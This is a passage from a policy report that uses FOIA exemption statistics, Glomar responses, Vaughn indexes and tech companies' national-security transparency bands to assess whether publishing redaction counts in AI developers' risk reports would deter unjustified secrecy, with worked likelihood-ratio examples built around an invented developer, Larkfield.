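The Flight 800 experiment is a special case because participants had just read about an alleged cover-up, but it shows that R can fall on honest developers too. If readers distrust every redaction equally, a developer gains little by redacting only what it must, and omissions become more attractive. R deters abuse only to the extent that it falls more heavily on abusive developers than on honest ones, which requires readers who can tell an unusual total from a normal one.

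### Who would use the figures?

*Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) uses the term "targeted transparency" for rules that make organisations publish standardised information to achieve a particular goal, such as safer food. The information works through what the paper calls an action cycle, in which an organisation publishes new information, users understand it and change what they do, and the organisation notices and responds. If any step fails, the information has no useful effect. Chris Parsons later applied this model to telecommunications companies' reports on government data requests (Citizen Lab, *Chris Parsons on the (in)effectiveness of voluntarily produced transparency reports*, 2017).

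Los Angeles County's restaurant grades are the standard example of successful disclosure. Since the late 1990s, restaurants there have had to display a hygiene grade of A, B or C in the window. *What Makes Transparency Work?* (Fung, Graham and Weil, 2009) reports that revenue rose at restaurants with high grades and fell at those with a C, that hygiene improved, and that hospital admissions for food-related illness dropped. People see the grade as they are deciding where to eat. Figures on medical errors helped patients much less, because patients mostly rely on their doctors and families when they choose a hospital and often have little choice.

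Redaction counts for AI developers look more like the hospital figures if the intended users are ordinary customers. Someone choosing an AI model to write code cares about its quality and price, and the victims of a catastrophe might never have been customers. Large business customers have more influence. A bank or hospital that buys access for thousands of employees could ask for an explanation before signing a contract, but it would probably do so only if the figures helped it assess its own risks.

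Regulators are the most promising users of counts and reasons, and the best precedent is mortgage lending. American banks must publish data on their mortgage loans by neighbourhood and by the borrower's race, sex and income. Fung and colleagues rate this system as highly effective. Advocacy groups used the data to build public cases against particular banks and negotiate with them, and regulators considered it when deciding whether to let banks merge. The data had consequences because regulators had power over the banks and could use it in a routine decision. The yearly audits that Illinois will require of AI developers from 2028 could play the same role as those merger decisions if auditors used the counts to decide which redactions to examine.

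Investors already read companies' figures, and companies watch investors' reactions closely. Investors would care about a high redaction count if it suggested a future lawsuit or scandal. But they might equally take many trade-secret redactions as a sign that the company has valuable technology, which would reward the secrecy that the count was meant to discourage.

Journalists can bring the figures to people who would never open a risk report, but they may misinterpret the figures. When American factories first published how many pounds of toxic chemicals they released, journalists treated the weight as a measure of danger and wrote about the "worst polluters". This encouraged managers to cut total weight instead of focusing on the most harmful chemicals. A headline about "the most secretive AI company" could likewise push a developer to make fewer redactions, perhaps by publishing something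 dangerous, without making the remaining redactions more honest.

Unlike most readers, some employees know what the company withheld. If Larkfield reports that it withheld 24 paragraphs as trade secrets, a member of its safety team who knows that the withheld material on page 47 isn't a trade secret can see that the figure is wrong. She can complain internally, go to the Attorney General or leave. Fung and colleagues found that labels on hazardous chemicals in workplaces had little impact, partly because workers had few other jobs to go to and little power to change conditions. Sought-after AI researchers have more job options and more leverage with their employers.

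Redaction counts are harder to check than the disclosures in these successful systems. A diner who doubts a restaurant's grade can look up the inspection report, but a reader who doubts Larkfield's total can't look up the missing paragraphs. Fung, Graham and colleagues (2007), in *Transparency Policies*, consider penalties for misreporting and rigorous enforcement essential even when users can check some of the facts themselves. Both matter more for redaction counts because readers can't see the withheld text.

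### How much does a high count prove?

Even a careful user needs to know how strongly a high count points to abuse. Suppose that honest developers make 8 redactions per report on average and abusive ones make 12. Suppose also that the counts follow a Poisson distribution, which describes events that happen independently at a steady average rate. The probability of exactly k redactions when the average is λ is then

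P(k) = λ^k × e^(−λ) / k!

Dividing the probability that an abusive developer makes k redactions by the probability that an honest one does gives a likelihood ratio of 1.5^k × e^(−4), which measures how strongly the count favours abuse over honesty. For a report with 12 redactions, the ratio is about 2.4 to 1, which is weak evidence of abuse. An honest developer would make 12 or more redactions in about one report in nine.

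Several reports together are much stronger evidence than one. If a developer averages 12 redactions per report over five reports, for a total of 60, the ratio is about 76 to 1, which is the single-report ratio (2.4 when rounded) raised to the fifth power. A developer that reports every three to six months, as Anthropic's policy provides, would take one to two years to get from its first report to its fifth.

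The probability that a developer is abusive depends on both the ratio and how common abuse is. If one developer in ten is abusive, a single report with 12 redactions raises the probability from 10 to 21 per cent, and five such reports raise it to 89 per cent. A regulator that can audit only a few developers would do well to choose one with a high count, but shouldn't punish it based on one report.

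These figures apply when all honest developers have the same average. But one developer may do more work on biological risks than another, or write longer reports, and so have more to withhold. The table shows what happens if honest developers' averages vary around 8, following a gamma distribution, and an abusive developer withholds 50% more than it would if it were honest.

| Standard deviation of honest developers' averages | One report with 12 redactions | Five reports with 60 in total | Limit as reports with 12 on average accumulate |
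|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 to 1 | 76 to 1 | No limit |
| 2 | 1.7 to 1 | 3.1 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| 4 | 1.3 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 |

With a standard deviation of 4, an honest developer might easily average 12 redactions, so the evidence from five reports almost disappears. Collecting more reports hardly helps, because they give a more precise estimate of this developer's average but don't show whether 12 is normal for it.

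Better comparisons can recover some of the signal. Rates adjust for the length of reports, and counts by ground let readers compare one developer's trade-secret redactions with another's. A developer's own history is a better comparison still. If Larkfield is known to have averaged 8 redactions per report while it was honest, 60 in five reports would again favour abuse by 76 to 1. But it is hard to find a period in which outsiders can be confident that a developer was honest, and none exists if it has abused secrecy from the start.

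Redactions also tend to come in groups, because a developer that decides to hide one training method may have to remove it from several places. If every decision produced two redactions, 60 redactions would come from 30 independent decisions, and the ratio would fall from 76 to about 9.

A count is least useful against a single serious abuse. Suppose Larkfield would withhold 39 paragraphs on average if it were honest, and 40 if it hid the monitoring failures. A report with 40 withheld paragraphs is then only 1.01 times as likely if Larkfield is hiding the failures as if it is honest, and that ratio doesn't depend on how important page 47 is.

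## What have freedom-of-information exemption statistics achieved?

There is little sign that publishing yearly totals of withholdings has by itself deterred US agencies from unjustified secrecy, but the totals have helped critics argue for a stricter law.

The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which Congress passed in 1966, lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless one of nine exemptions applies. If an exemption covers only part of a record, the agency normally redacts that part and releases the rest. Every agency sends an annual report to the Attorney General and posts it online. The report covers how many requests the agency handled, how they ended and how often it cited each exemption. The Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026) combines the reports of 117 agencies. The table shows the exemptions most relevant to this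 report.

| Exemption | What it protects | Share of all exemption citations, fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Personal privacy | 36.02% |
| 7(C) | Personal privacy in law enforcement records | 25.07% |
| 7(E) | Law enforcement techniques and guidelines | 23.45% |
| 3 | Information that another statute keeps secret | 7.11% |
| 5 | Privileged internal communications, including deliberations | 6.03% |
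| 4 | Trade secrets and confidential commercial information | 0.68% |
| 1 | Classified national security information | 0.21% |

AI developers mostly cite trade secrets and security as reasons for withholding information. The nearest equivalents, Exemptions 4 and 1, make up less than 1 per cent of exemptions cited. The Department of Homeland Security handled 61 per cent of all requests, largely for immigration files, which contain many names and details of police procedures. Each exemption's share therefore reflects what people ask for more than how secretive the government is.

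The statistics also don't measure how much text agencies remove. The Department of Justice's reporting handbook (2024) tells agencies to count each exemption once per request. In its example, an agency makes one redaction under Exemption 3, three under Exemption 5 and eight under Exemption 6, and records three citations instead of twelve. Once an agency has cited Exemption 5 in a response, it can black out another hundred pages on the same ground without changing its figures. If Larkfield, the invented AI developer, followed this rule, it would report one use of each of its four grounds instead of 40 withheld paragraphs. Hiding the monitoring failures on page 47 as a trade secret would not change the total, because the report contains 23 other trade-secret redactions.

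### One year, four release rates

Agencies processed 1,635,055 requests in fiscal 2025. For 824,767 of them, they decided under the exemptions whether to release or withhold records or, occasionally, whether to admit that any existed. They closed the other 49.56 per cent for procedural or administrative reasons. The same year gives four very different results, depending on the denominator and on what counts as a release.

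| What counts as a release | Number of requests | Share of requests decided on the exemptions | Share of all requests processed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records released in full or in part | 772,999 | 93.72% | 47.28% |
| Records released in full | about 156,000 | 18.9% | 9.54% |

The government can truthfully say that it released records in 94 per cent of the cases it decided, even though fewer than one request in ten produced everything the requester asked for. The first figure is high because it includes partial releases, whether the agency removed one telephone number or nearly every line. Counted this way, Larkfield would have a release rate of 100 per cent, although it published its risk report with 40 paragraphs missing.

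The headline rate can also hide a large change. According to the Department of Justice's *Summary of Annual FOIA Reports for Fiscal Year 2017*, agencies released at least some records in 92.5 per cent of the requests they decided that year, slightly less than in 2025. But they released the records in full in 34.5 per cent of them, nearly twice the 2025 share. Between 2017 and 2025, full releases fell from 180,105 to about 156,000, while partial releases doubled from 302,658 to about 617,000. Someone who saw only the headline rate would have concluded that agencies had become slightly more open. We can't tell from the totals whether agencies became more secretive or received more requests for files that contain other people's names.

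The larger denominator includes many procedural closures that involve no secrecy. In 29.73 per cent of all requests the agency said it had no records, and another 3.24 per cent were duplicates. Counting these as failures to release makes the government look worse than it is, but leaving them all out is too generous, because an agency may have found no records after a bad search, which no exemption count would show. Readers can see the problem because the government publishes both denominators and a breakdown of the closures. They could not have worked out the other three rates from the 93.72 per cent alone.

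### Did the figures restrain Exemption 5?

Exemption 5 is the best test of deterrence, because it gives officials a lot of discretion and both a president and Congress have tried to limit its use. It exists so that officials can advise each other frankly. John Podesta, later an adviser to President Obama, called it the "withhold it because you want to" exemption, according to *The Next FOIA Fight* (2014), a post on Unredacted, the blog of the National Security Archive, a private group that requests and publishes government records.

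In 2009 President Obama and Attorney General Eric Holder told agencies to presume in favour of disclosure. Congress went further with the FOIA Improvement Act of 2016, which lets agencies withhold exempt information only if they reasonably foresee that releasing it would cause harm, or if another law forbids its release. The act also stopped agencies from using Exemption 5 to protect deliberations that are 25 or more years old. Agencies published how often they used Exemption 5 before and after both changes.

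| Fiscal year | Times agencies cited Exemption 5 |
|---|---|
| 2009 | about 71,700 |
| 2011 | about 56,000 |
| 2012 | more than 79,000 |
| 2013 | 81,752 |
| 2018 | 61,135 |

The 2013 and 2018 figures come from *The “Most Abused” Freedom of Information Act Exemption*, an analysis by the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group. The 2009 figure follows from POGO's statement that Homeland Security's 59,510 citations were 83 per cent of that year's total. The 2011 figure follows from Senator Patrick Leahy's statement that use rose by 41 per cent in 2012.

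At first the directives seemed to be working. During the Obama presidency's third Sunshine Week (an annual week of events about open government), a White House official pointed to the falling use of Exemption 5 as a success. Its use then rose to a record, and agencies cited it about 46 per cent more often in 2013 than in 2011. This happened even though the president had told agencies to withhold less and they knew throughout that they would have to publish the numbers.

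The rise had political consequences. Leahy, who chaired the Senate committee responsible for FOIA, quoted the count at a hearing in March 2014 as evidence that exemptions were hindering the public's right to know. Asked about the increase, Melanie Pustay, the official in charge of FOIA policy at the Department of Justice, said agencies were withholding more lawyers' work and legal advice, which she said they could not release at their discretion. Unredacted pointed out that her department's guidance said they could. The published total couldn't show whether she was right about the cause, because it combines all the privileges that Exemption 5 covers. The Department of Justice names deliberative process, attorney work product and attorney-client communications as the three that agencies invoke most often. AI developers could cause the same confusion by using a ground as broad as "intellectual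 property".

Reformers got their law in 2016. The counts probably helped by showing that the exemption was widely used, but they were only part of the case. Unredacted also used examples that made people angry and showed that some of this use was hard to defend. For instance, the Justice Department had withheld dozens of pages from a history of the government's hunt for Nazis, and readers could judge those redactions for themselves from a leaked copy.

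It is harder to say why agencies used Exemption 5 less after 2013. POGO notes that the fall began before the 2016 act, so the act can't have started it. Bad publicity might have, since Leahy's hearing took place midway through fiscal 2014. Fewer requests don't fully explain the fall, because the share of processed requests in which agencies cited the exemption also fell, from 12 per cent in 2013 to about 7 per cent in 2018.

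Broken down by agency, the figures make government-wide deterrence look unlikely, at least over the longer period. Between 2009 and 2018, Homeland Security's citations fell from 59,510 to 32,962, while those in the rest of the government more than doubled, from roughly 12,000 to 28,173. The total fell only because of Homeland Security's drop, which could easily reflect a change in how it handled immigration files. If publishing the figures had made officials more careful, citations should have fallen at other agencies too.

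Every agency has to publish its exemption counts, so there is no comparison group, and the use of exemptions might have risen even faster without the counts. Still, the pattern fits the idea that a count matters when someone with power uses it, and that officials otherwise pay it little attention.

### What a finer breakdown can show

For Exemption 3, agencies must also name the statute that they say requires secrecy, which makes the figures more useful. The Department of Justice's *Statutes Used by Federal Departments and Agencies in Conjunction with Exemption 3* lists how often each agency cited each statute in fiscal 2023. For example, the Department of Health and Human Services made 38 of the 49 citations of a provision that protects the names of employees who complain to an inspector general.

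*Freedom of Information Act* (2021), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, used such data for fiscal 2010 to 2019. It found that 91 agencies had relied on 256 statutes more than 525,000 times. Use of Exemption 3 more than doubled from 2012 to 2019, while the number of requests processed grew by only 32 per cent. Partial denials on any ground grew by 76 per cent and full denials by 10 per cent. The study also found that citations of a section of the Bank Secrecy Act jumped from 958 in 2016 to 3,209 in 2017. From 2017 to 2019, agencies cited 19 statutes that none of them had used in the previous seven years. Congress had passed or amended only four of these since 2016.

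An auditor would want to know why agencies began using 15 older laws to withhold information. There may be an innocent reason, such as nobody having asked for the information before. The study describes the trends but doesn't assess whether the withholding was justified.

Use of Exemption 3 grew over roughly the same years in which use of Exemption 5 shrank, but it is doubtful that officials were generally switching from a ground that attracted criticism to one that didn't. The most common Exemption 3 statute covers visa records, and an official who withholds a visa file would seldom have had Exemption 5 as an alternative.

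### Replies that neither confirm nor deny

An agency can refuse even to say whether it has the records. FOIA specialists call this a Glomar response, after the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) used in 1974 to try to raise a sunken Soviet submarine. According to *NCND/Glomar* (2024), a guide by the Office of Government Information Services (OGIS), the federal FOIA ombudsman, the billionaire Howard Hughes had provided the cover story that the ship would mine the ocean floor. When a journalist asked for records about the project in 1975, the CIA answered that it could neither confirm nor deny that they existed.

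Agencies now use the same answer for other reasons, especially privacy. If a reporter asks an agency's police branch for its file on a named person, replying that the file exists but is exempt would reveal that the person had been under investigation. An agency that gives this answer usually doesn't search for the records, so it may not know whether they exist.

In the annual reports, a Glomar response counts as a full or partial denial under whichever exemption the agency cites, and the reports give no separate total for these responses. The Department of Justice asks for that total in another yearly report, but only from agencies that track it. Its *Summary of Agency Chief FOIA Officer Reports for 2025* says that 44 agencies tracked Glomar responses in at least some of their offices and had issued about 1,960. The Department of Energy's *DOE Chief FOIA Officer Report 2026* answers the same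 question, "This information is not tracked at the Department."

Journalists' lawyers have tried to fill the gap by asking every federal agency and component for data on its Glomar responses. *We FOIA'd every federal agency for their 'Glomar' responses*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, reports that nearly 300 replied with data, which showed more than 5,000 Glomar responses from fiscal 2017 to 2021. The National Security Agency issued over half of them. The FBI refused to take part, saying that it would have to create records or do research, and the CIA had not answered by March 2024.

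The NSA, one of the most secretive agencies in the government, reported more than 2,700 refusals without revealing what any of them concerned. This matters for AI developers who might say that their redactions are too sensitive to count. FOIA's annual reports also include a count for "exclusions", a small group of law enforcement and national security records that agencies may treat as outside the act. A requester may get no indication that these records exist. Four agencies used exclusions 75 times in fiscal 2025, according to the Department of Justice, down from 125 the year before. The government therefore publishes a total for exclusions but does not require one for Glomar responses, though the National Security Archive has urged the federal FOIA Advisory Committee to recommend one.

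The survey also shows how one organisation can dominate a combined breakdown. Across all responses, agencies most often cited Exemption 3, for records that other statutes keep secret, and Exemption 1, for classified records. With the NSA excluded, 79 per cent of responses cited the law enforcement exemption and 66 per cent cited the personal privacy exemption. An industry-wide total for AI developers could mislead readers in the same way if one company made most of the redactions.

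### Closures and delays

An agency can also avoid releasing a record without citing any exemption. Some agencies write to people whose requests have long been pending, ask whether they are still interested, and close the request if they don't reply. This is sometimes reasonable, since people lose interest, but the agency usually caused the delay.

OGIS (2016) reviewed these letters and found that agencies seemed to close few requests this way. It looked at seven FOIA offices where it thought the letters might matter most. According to its findings in FOIA Advisor's *FOIA News*, those offices closed at most 2,535 of 46,019 requests (5.5 per cent) this way in fiscal 2014, a count that includes people who withdrew their requests for other reasons. OGIS also found that agencies reported these closures in different ways because nobody had told them how to do it. The data also left out what annoyed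 people most, such as how long the agency had taken before it wrote.

Agencies now have a rule for these closures, but it makes them harder to see. The Department of Justice's handbook lets an agency report a request as "withdrawn" if the requester doesn't answer its letter within a reasonable time, which must be at least 30 working days. Withdrawals made up 1.77 per cent of all requests in fiscal 2025, or about 29,000. That total doesn't separate people who changed their minds from people who missed a letter.

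The Department of Energy's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) "Still Interested" Inquiry* (2025) took the practice much further. The public notice gave everyone with an open request from before October 2024 at the department's headquarters 30 days to send an email with the right reference number, or the department might close the request. The department blamed a rapid increase in requests, some of them from bots. The notice affected 93 requests from the National Security Archive, the oldest of which had been waiting for more than a decade. American Oversight (2026), which brought the case against the policy, reports that a federal court struck it down in August 2026. The court held that FOIA doesn't let agencies impose extra conditions on requesters because the agencies have failed to process requests on time.

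Agencies have set shorter deadlines at other stages of the process. The National Security Archive's *Clarify or Close* (2026) describes 26 cases from 2024 and 2025 in which agencies asked the group to clarify or narrow requests that the group considered clear enough. In 18 of these cases, the agency threatened to close the request. After one search found 92,823 pages that might be relevant, the Department of Energy gave the group three business days to narrow its request and said it would otherwise consider the request "voluntarily withdrawn".

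Closing requests as withdrawn can raise an agency's release rate. Suppose an agency has 1,000 requests, and would release something in response to 900 and refuse the other 100 entirely. Its release rate is 90 per cent. If it closes 50 of those 100 as withdrawn instead of refusing them, the rate rises to 94.7 per cent, although the agency has released nothing more.

Requests that are still waiting don't appear in the exemption counts either. At the end of fiscal 2025 agencies had a backlog of 339,671 requests, 27 per cent more than a year earlier. A request joins the backlog when it has been open for longer than the legal limit of 20 working days, or up to 30 in unusual circumstances. Lack of staff is one likely reason for the increase. OGIS's *The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) found that the number of full-time FOIA staff at 25 major agencies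 had fallen by 16 per cent in a year. For someone who needed a document for last year's election, the delay had the same effect as a refusal, but the request may never appear in the exemption figures.

Backlogs, however, provide the best evidence that FOIA statistics can change what agencies do. The National Security Archive credits its earlier audits with prompting a 2007 law that made agencies report their ten oldest open requests. Closing the ten oldest has since become an internal goal. The Department of Justice reports that the Federal Aviation Administration includes targets for its oldest requests and its backlog in its business plans, and that a branch of the Department of Agriculture tracks similar goals monthly. The measurable goals among the Department of Justice's examples mostly concern speed and backlogs, and none is about citing exemptions less often.

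An agency can meet a backlog target by answering requests or by closing them unanswered, and the Department of Energy gave reducing its backlog as one reason for its mass closure of requests.

### British figures

The UK's Cabinet Office publishes quarterly and yearly statistics on requests made to about forty central government bodies under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. They show how many requests each body granted or refused, which exemptions it used and whether it replied on time. The main measure is the share of "resolvable" requests that a body granted in full. Resolvable requests exclude any that lapsed, needed clarification or sought information the body didn't have. Because this measure doesn't count partial releases as successes, it is harder to inflate than the American figure of 93.72 per cent. But British bodies can still remove a request from the denominator by asking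 the requester to clarify it.

The most obvious gap is that the Cabinet Office's figures leave out councils, police forces and hospitals, which also have to answer requests. The statistics also show little about how departments reach decisions. In 2020 the news website openDemocracy drew attention to the Clearing House, a Cabinet Office unit that advised departments on how to answer sensitive requests. In 2021 a tribunal criticised the Cabinet Office's lack of transparency about the unit, and a parliamentary committee then held an inquiry. If the unit's advice led a department to refuse a request, the statistics would show only a refusal under an ordinary exemption, so readers could not tell from years of detailed totals whether the unit was influencing decisions.

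### How do unjustified redactions come to light?

The cases that POGO collected show that outsiders usually discover an agency's misuse of Exemption 5 by seeing another copy of the records without those redactions. POGO and National Public Radio had separately requested many of the same records about an immigration detention centre in California. Homeland Security blacked out large parts of POGO's copies under Exemption 5 but didn't cite that exemption in the radio network's copies of the same records. POGO could therefore read what the department had hidden from it, including criticism of mental health care at the centre. In another case, someone leaked emails about a freeze on military aid to Ukraine a few weeks after the government had released a redacted version. One redacted passage said that the president had ordered the freeze to continue.

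In the yearly statistics, each of these responses would look like any other partial release under Exemption 5. Outsiders could recognise the problem only because they had the original text.

Appeals give a rougher idea of how often agencies withhold information wrongly. A requester can ask the agency to reconsider, and in fiscal 2017 the government reversed itself in more than a third of challenged cases, according to Talking Points Memo's *Trump Admin Sets New Gov’t Record For Censoring, Withholding Files Under FOIA*. But people appealed in only about 4.3 per cent of the cases in which an agency found records and withheld something. Requesters probably challenged the weakest decisions, so the reversal rate can't be applied to all withholdings. Reversals also don't always concern redactions, since the Department of Justice's handbook counts an appeal as partly reversed or remanded if the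 agency has to search again, even when the redactions stand.

If an appeal fails, the requester can sue, and the agency must then justify each withholding in a Vaughn index, which no yearly report requires. The index is named after Robert Vaughn, a law professor who sued for government reports on how agencies managed their staff. The agency he sued had claimed that exemptions covered the reports without explaining which parts were exempt and why. In 1973 a federal appeals court in Washington objected that Vaughn could not argue against redactions he knew nothing about, and that judges should not have to search hundreds of pages for the agency's justification. It required an itemised explanation that matched each exemption to the part of the document it was supposed to cover.

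A typical index entry gives a document's date, author, recipient and length, describes the missing part in general terms, names the exemption and says why it applies. To withhold an email under Exemption 5, for example, an official has to say what decision it was helping to make, a detail that a yearly total omits. The requester's lawyer may know that the agency had already made that decision when someone sent the email. The agency also bears the burden of proof, so to claim the deliberative privilege it must show that a record was both "predecisional and deliberative", as FOIA Wiki's *Deliberative Process Privilege* explains. If it fails, the judge can order it to release the record.

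Judges can also read the originals. In a case that POGO describes, the Justice Department had released the first sentence of a White House email but withheld the next sentence and an attachment under Exemption 5, partly on the grounds that they contained a request for legal advice. Judge James Boasberg read the full version and found neither such a request nor anything that would expose the government's deliberations. Because a judge may do this, officials have a reason to redact carefully, at least when they expect a lawsuit. In the deterrence condition, an index raises p, the chance that someone shows the withholding to be unjustified, far more than a total does.

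The 2016 act was supposed to bring some of this discipline to ordinary requests, but agencies can satisfy part of it with a standard sentence that takes little effort to add. By 2025, 63 of the 75 agencies that received more than 50 requests a year told requesters in their response letters that they had considered whether release would cause foreseeable harm, according to the Department of Justice. The Department of Energy's procedure sounds more demanding, because the department asks the people who hold the records to explain the harm and requires its lawyers to approve every withholding. But the same department tried to close thousands of old requests, which suggests that an agency can be careful about redactions and still find other ways not to release records.

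The Vaughn index has limits too. Few requesters can afford to sue. Because an index takes time to write, courts let agencies group similar documents or, in very large cases, describe only a sample. Entries can also be too vague to explain much. An agency that neither confirms nor denies having the records can't list them at all. It must instead give the court a public statement that explains its refusal in as much detail as possible, and courts defer heavily to such statements, according to FOIA Wiki.

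An index from an AI developer would also lack most of the legal force that backs a FOIA index. A FOIA requester can sue an agency over a single withheld paragraph, but under California's act only the Attorney General can sue a developer. Larkfield could describe page 47 as "technical details of a monitoring tool" and expect no judge to compare that description with the page.

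## What have company reports on government data requests achieved?

Technology and telephone companies have published totals of government demands for their customers' data since 2010. The totals have exposed a large gap in the official US statistics on wiretaps, and some companies have improved their reports after criticism. There is much less evidence that the reports have made governments more open.

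*A Spotlight on Transparency* (Singh, 2020) says Google published the first such report in 2010 to meet its obligations under the principles of the Global Network Initiative, a coalition that promotes free expression and privacy. *Mixed traditions* (Ballard and Parsons, 2022) cites a count of technology companies worldwide that published transparency reports, which rose from two in 2012 to 71 in 2020. The number grew mainly because Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, leaked documents in 2013 that named companies whose customers' data the government was collecting. Customers lost confidence in those companies, which wanted to show that the demands affected very few accounts.

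A detailed report gives the number of requests, their legal basis, the number of accounts they covered and the share of requests the company complied with. If an email company received 400 search warrants covering 650 accounts, and handed over data in response to 340 of the warrants, it would report 400 requests, 650 accounts and a compliance rate of 85 per cent. A reader who saw only the number of requests would underestimate how many customers the police were interested in.

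US companies can publish the exact number of requests they receive in criminal investigations, but national security requests usually come with a gag order. The FBI can use a national security letter to demand records such as a subscriber's details and the numbers she called, but not what she said. With an order under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which a special court usually has to approve, the government can also demand the content of her messages.

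### Reporting in bands

In June 2013 Google asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court for permission to publish how many national security requests it received. Microsoft, Yahoo, Facebook and LinkedIn filed similar motions, according to EFF, a digital rights group. The dispute ended on 27 January 2014, when the Department of Justice (2014) sent the five companies a letter.

According to the letter, the government had offered companies two options the previous summer. A company could publish a single total for all criminal and national security requests, in bands of 1,000. Or it could publish exact figures for criminal requests and a band of 1,000 for national security letters, but then it had to leave out FISA orders.

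The settlement let companies publish exact figures for criminal requests and report national security requests in one of two ways. They could report national security letters, FISA orders for content and FISA orders for other data separately, in bands of 1,000, along with the number of accounts or other identifiers each type affected. Or they could combine all national security requests into one total, in bands of 250. Companies had to wait six months before publishing FISA figures. The government could keep its first order on a new product out of the figures for two years, to avoid revealing too soon that it could collect data from the product. A week later, six companies published their first figures under these terms (Liedtke, 2014, *Internet firms release data on NSA requests*).

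Congress wrote the bands into law in the USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 and added narrower ones. In *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (2023), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on the bands and set out the four options companies now have.

| What the company reports | How often | Width of the bands |
|---|---|---|
| Letters, FISA content orders and FISA non-content orders, with some breakdown by legal authority | Every six months | 1,000 |
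| The same three types, without that breakdown | Every six months | 500 |
| One total for all national security requests | Every six months | 250 |
| One total for all national security requests | Every year | 100 |

To use narrower bands, a company has to publish less detail or report less often. The lowest band in every option starts at zero, so it never shows whether a company received any requests.

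The court gives the example of a company that received one FISA order for content, three for other data and no letters. If it chose bands of 500, it would report "0–499" three times. A company that received 499 of each would publish the same figures, despite receiving 1,497 requests instead of four. If these were full-year totals and both companies chose the yearly option, they would report 0–99 and 1,400–1,499. Readers could then tell the companies apart, but would not know whether the government had demanded messages or only billing records.

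Bands also hide changes. The number of letters a company receives could rise from 10 to 480 without changing its published figure, while a rise from 499 to 500 would move it into the next band. The uncertainty grows when readers add up several companies' figures. Twenty companies that each report 0–499 could have received anywhere from 0 to 9,980 letters in total.

*An Empirical Analysis on the Use and Reporting of National Security Letters* (Bellon, Haller and colleagues, 2025) covers 41 American companies that had published something about these letters. The vast majority reported the lowest band. Thirteen said they had never received a letter, which was presumably allowed because the restrictions apply only to companies under a gag order. If one of those thirteen later switched to "0–249", readers could guess that it had received a letter.

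### Can a count reveal a secret?

The Department of Justice's *Response of the United States to Motions for Declaratory Judgment* (September 2013) set out the government's case against exact counts. The main concern was that the figures would reveal the government's capabilities. For example, a foreign spy might choose a messaging service that reports no FISA orders for content over one that reports 300. If her service's figure later rose to five, she would learn that the government could now collect messages there, and she would switch again. The government added that adversaries could feed it false information through a channel they knew it was watching. It also warned that adversaries could combine seemingly harmless figures with other information to complete a "mosaic".

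The government was willing to let companies report a single total for criminal and national security requests, because an adversary could not tell from it whether a company was handing over messages or just names. It also planned to publish exact nationwide totals for each type of national security request, because these would not identify any company. The danger it described came from numbers linked to a particular service, type of request and period.

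The companies replied that they did not want to identify anyone under surveillance. They read the secrecy orders as protecting only particular targets, and argued that totals from such large companies could not reveal a target. They also cited their right to free speech and the public debate about surveillance. This account comes from a filing in which the government complained that the companies barely addressed the harm to its methods. If so, the two sides were largely arguing about different risks.

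Twitter was not one of the five companies in the settlement. In April 2014 it sent the FBI a draft report on the second half of 2013. It wanted to publish exact figures for government data requests, including any zeros, as well as counts in bands of 100 and 25 that started at one. The FBI refused, though it would have let Twitter tell users that the requests affected only "an infinitesimally small percentage" of them. Twitter sued that October.

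The trial judge at first found the government's evidence insufficient, but ruled for the government after reading more detailed classified statements. All three appeals judges agreed with the result in March 2023. In the public version of the evidence, FBI official Jay Tabb argued that Twitter's figures would give terrorists "a roadmap" to surveillance on its service. He said they would show whether surveillance was growing, whether it included content, and whether Twitter had ever received a particular type of order. He also said other companies would then want to publish the same details. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 8 January 2024, according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*, so the company still could not publish its figures for 2013 nearly ten years after submitting its draft.

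Outsiders can't easily judge how strong the government's case was. The majority wrote that their conclusion depended mainly on the classified material, which the government would not show to Twitter's outside lawyer even after he passed a background check. The third judge thought the public evidence was enough, but partly because courts must give significant weight to the government's view of national security. The decision establishes that the government may impose the bands, but it gives the public little evidence that publishing a figure such as "1–24" would have helped anyone escape surveillance.

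AI developers could make a similar argument against publishing counts of their redactions. Suppose Larkfield publishes risk reports on three successive models. The chapters on biological weapons contain no public-safety redactions in the first two reports and nine in the third. Readers might guess that the newest model can provide dangerous information. A sudden rise in trade-secret redactions might likewise suggest to rivals that Larkfield has a new training method.

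But the argument is weaker here. A spy who learns where the government is looking can avoid surveillance by switching to another service. Knowing that three more paragraphs are missing doesn't let a rival copy a training method or give an attacker the dangerous instructions. Larkfield could reduce the remaining risk by giving one total for the whole report instead of one per chapter, or by delaying the most sensitive figures. Bands could also help if they were narrow enough. In bands of 100, each of Larkfield's four grounds for redaction would always appear as 0–99. In bands of five, it would report 20–24 redactions for trade secrets, 5–9 each for cybersecurity and public safety, and 0–4 for privacy, so readers could still see what it mostly withholds.

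### Effects on companies and governments

Christopher Parsons applied the targeted transparency model to telecommunications companies' reports and concluded in 2017 that the reports were only partially effective in changing behaviour, according to the abstract published by Citizen Lab, the research group where he worked. Companies sometimes added information to their reports, but governments did not necessarily reveal more about their own activities. He also warned that a common standard could make reports easier to compare while hiding as much about the companies as it revealed.

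The US government became more open between 2013 and 2015, when it agreed to publish national totals and allowed companies to report in bands. Snowden's leak explains this better than the company reports do. When the Director of National Intelligence declassified the banded figures in 2014, he cited the "exceptional circumstances" that the leak had created, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2024). The companies' lawsuits and negotiations probably influenced how much they could publish, but few companies had published reports before the leak.

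Ballard and Parsons later examined the reports of 13 telecommunications companies in Canada, the UK and the US, published between 2013 and 2020. They scored each company on five criteria:

- how detailed its figures were;
- whether it published regularly and kept old reports available;
- whether customers could find out about requests for their own data;
- how well it explained its own procedures;
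- how well it explained the laws and outside bodies that affected it.

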